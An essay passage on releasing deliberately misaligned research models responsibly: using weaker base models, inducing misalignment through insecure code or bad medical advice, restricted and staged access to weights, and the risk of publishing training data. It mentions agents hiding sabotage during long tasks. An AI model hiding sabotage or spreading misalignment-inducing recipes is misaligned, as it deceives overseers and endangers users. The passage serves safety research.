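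Using a weaker base model is the simplest option, and many projects lose nothing by it, but it doesn't suit all of them. A team that wants to study misalignment caused by training on insecure code may not find it reliably in models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The team could instead train a small model on bad medical advice, which misaligned every model Schreiber and Goldstein tried. The choice is harder when a model's ability is part of what the researchers want to study. For example, a small model can't do a 40-hour job, so it can't show how an agent would hide sabotage during one.

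For those cases, restricted access keeps most of the scientific value. The loosest form lets approved researchers download the weights, which relies on all of them to keep the files private. Meta tried this with its first Llama model in 2023, and the weights were on a public forum within about a week. A safer form keeps the model on the team's servers, where outside researchers can question it and perhaps read its internal activity. The team can then keep records and switch the model off. This works better for testing auditing tools than for retraining the model, and the team has to pay for it as long as anyone wants to use it.

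Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service, and the weights came last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the safety evaluation took two weeks. Staging makes sense for an ordinary model, because testers may find a danger that the developer missed. It helps less with a misaligned research model, because the fault is already known and two weeks of testing won't remove it. Testers could still check whether the model does anything worse than intended when it has tools, a question the published tests of AuditBench didn't cover.

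Withholding a misaligned model's weights protects people only if the researchers also consider the risk of publishing its training data and code, which others could later use to make a stronger open model misaligned. Open models now do roughly what closed models did four to seven months ago, so the abilities of today's closed models are a fair guide to what the same data and code will produce by the middle of next year. Before releasing data and code that train a harmful habit, the team could use them once on the strongest open model available, in an isolated environment, to see whether the habit carries over into how the model uses tools.
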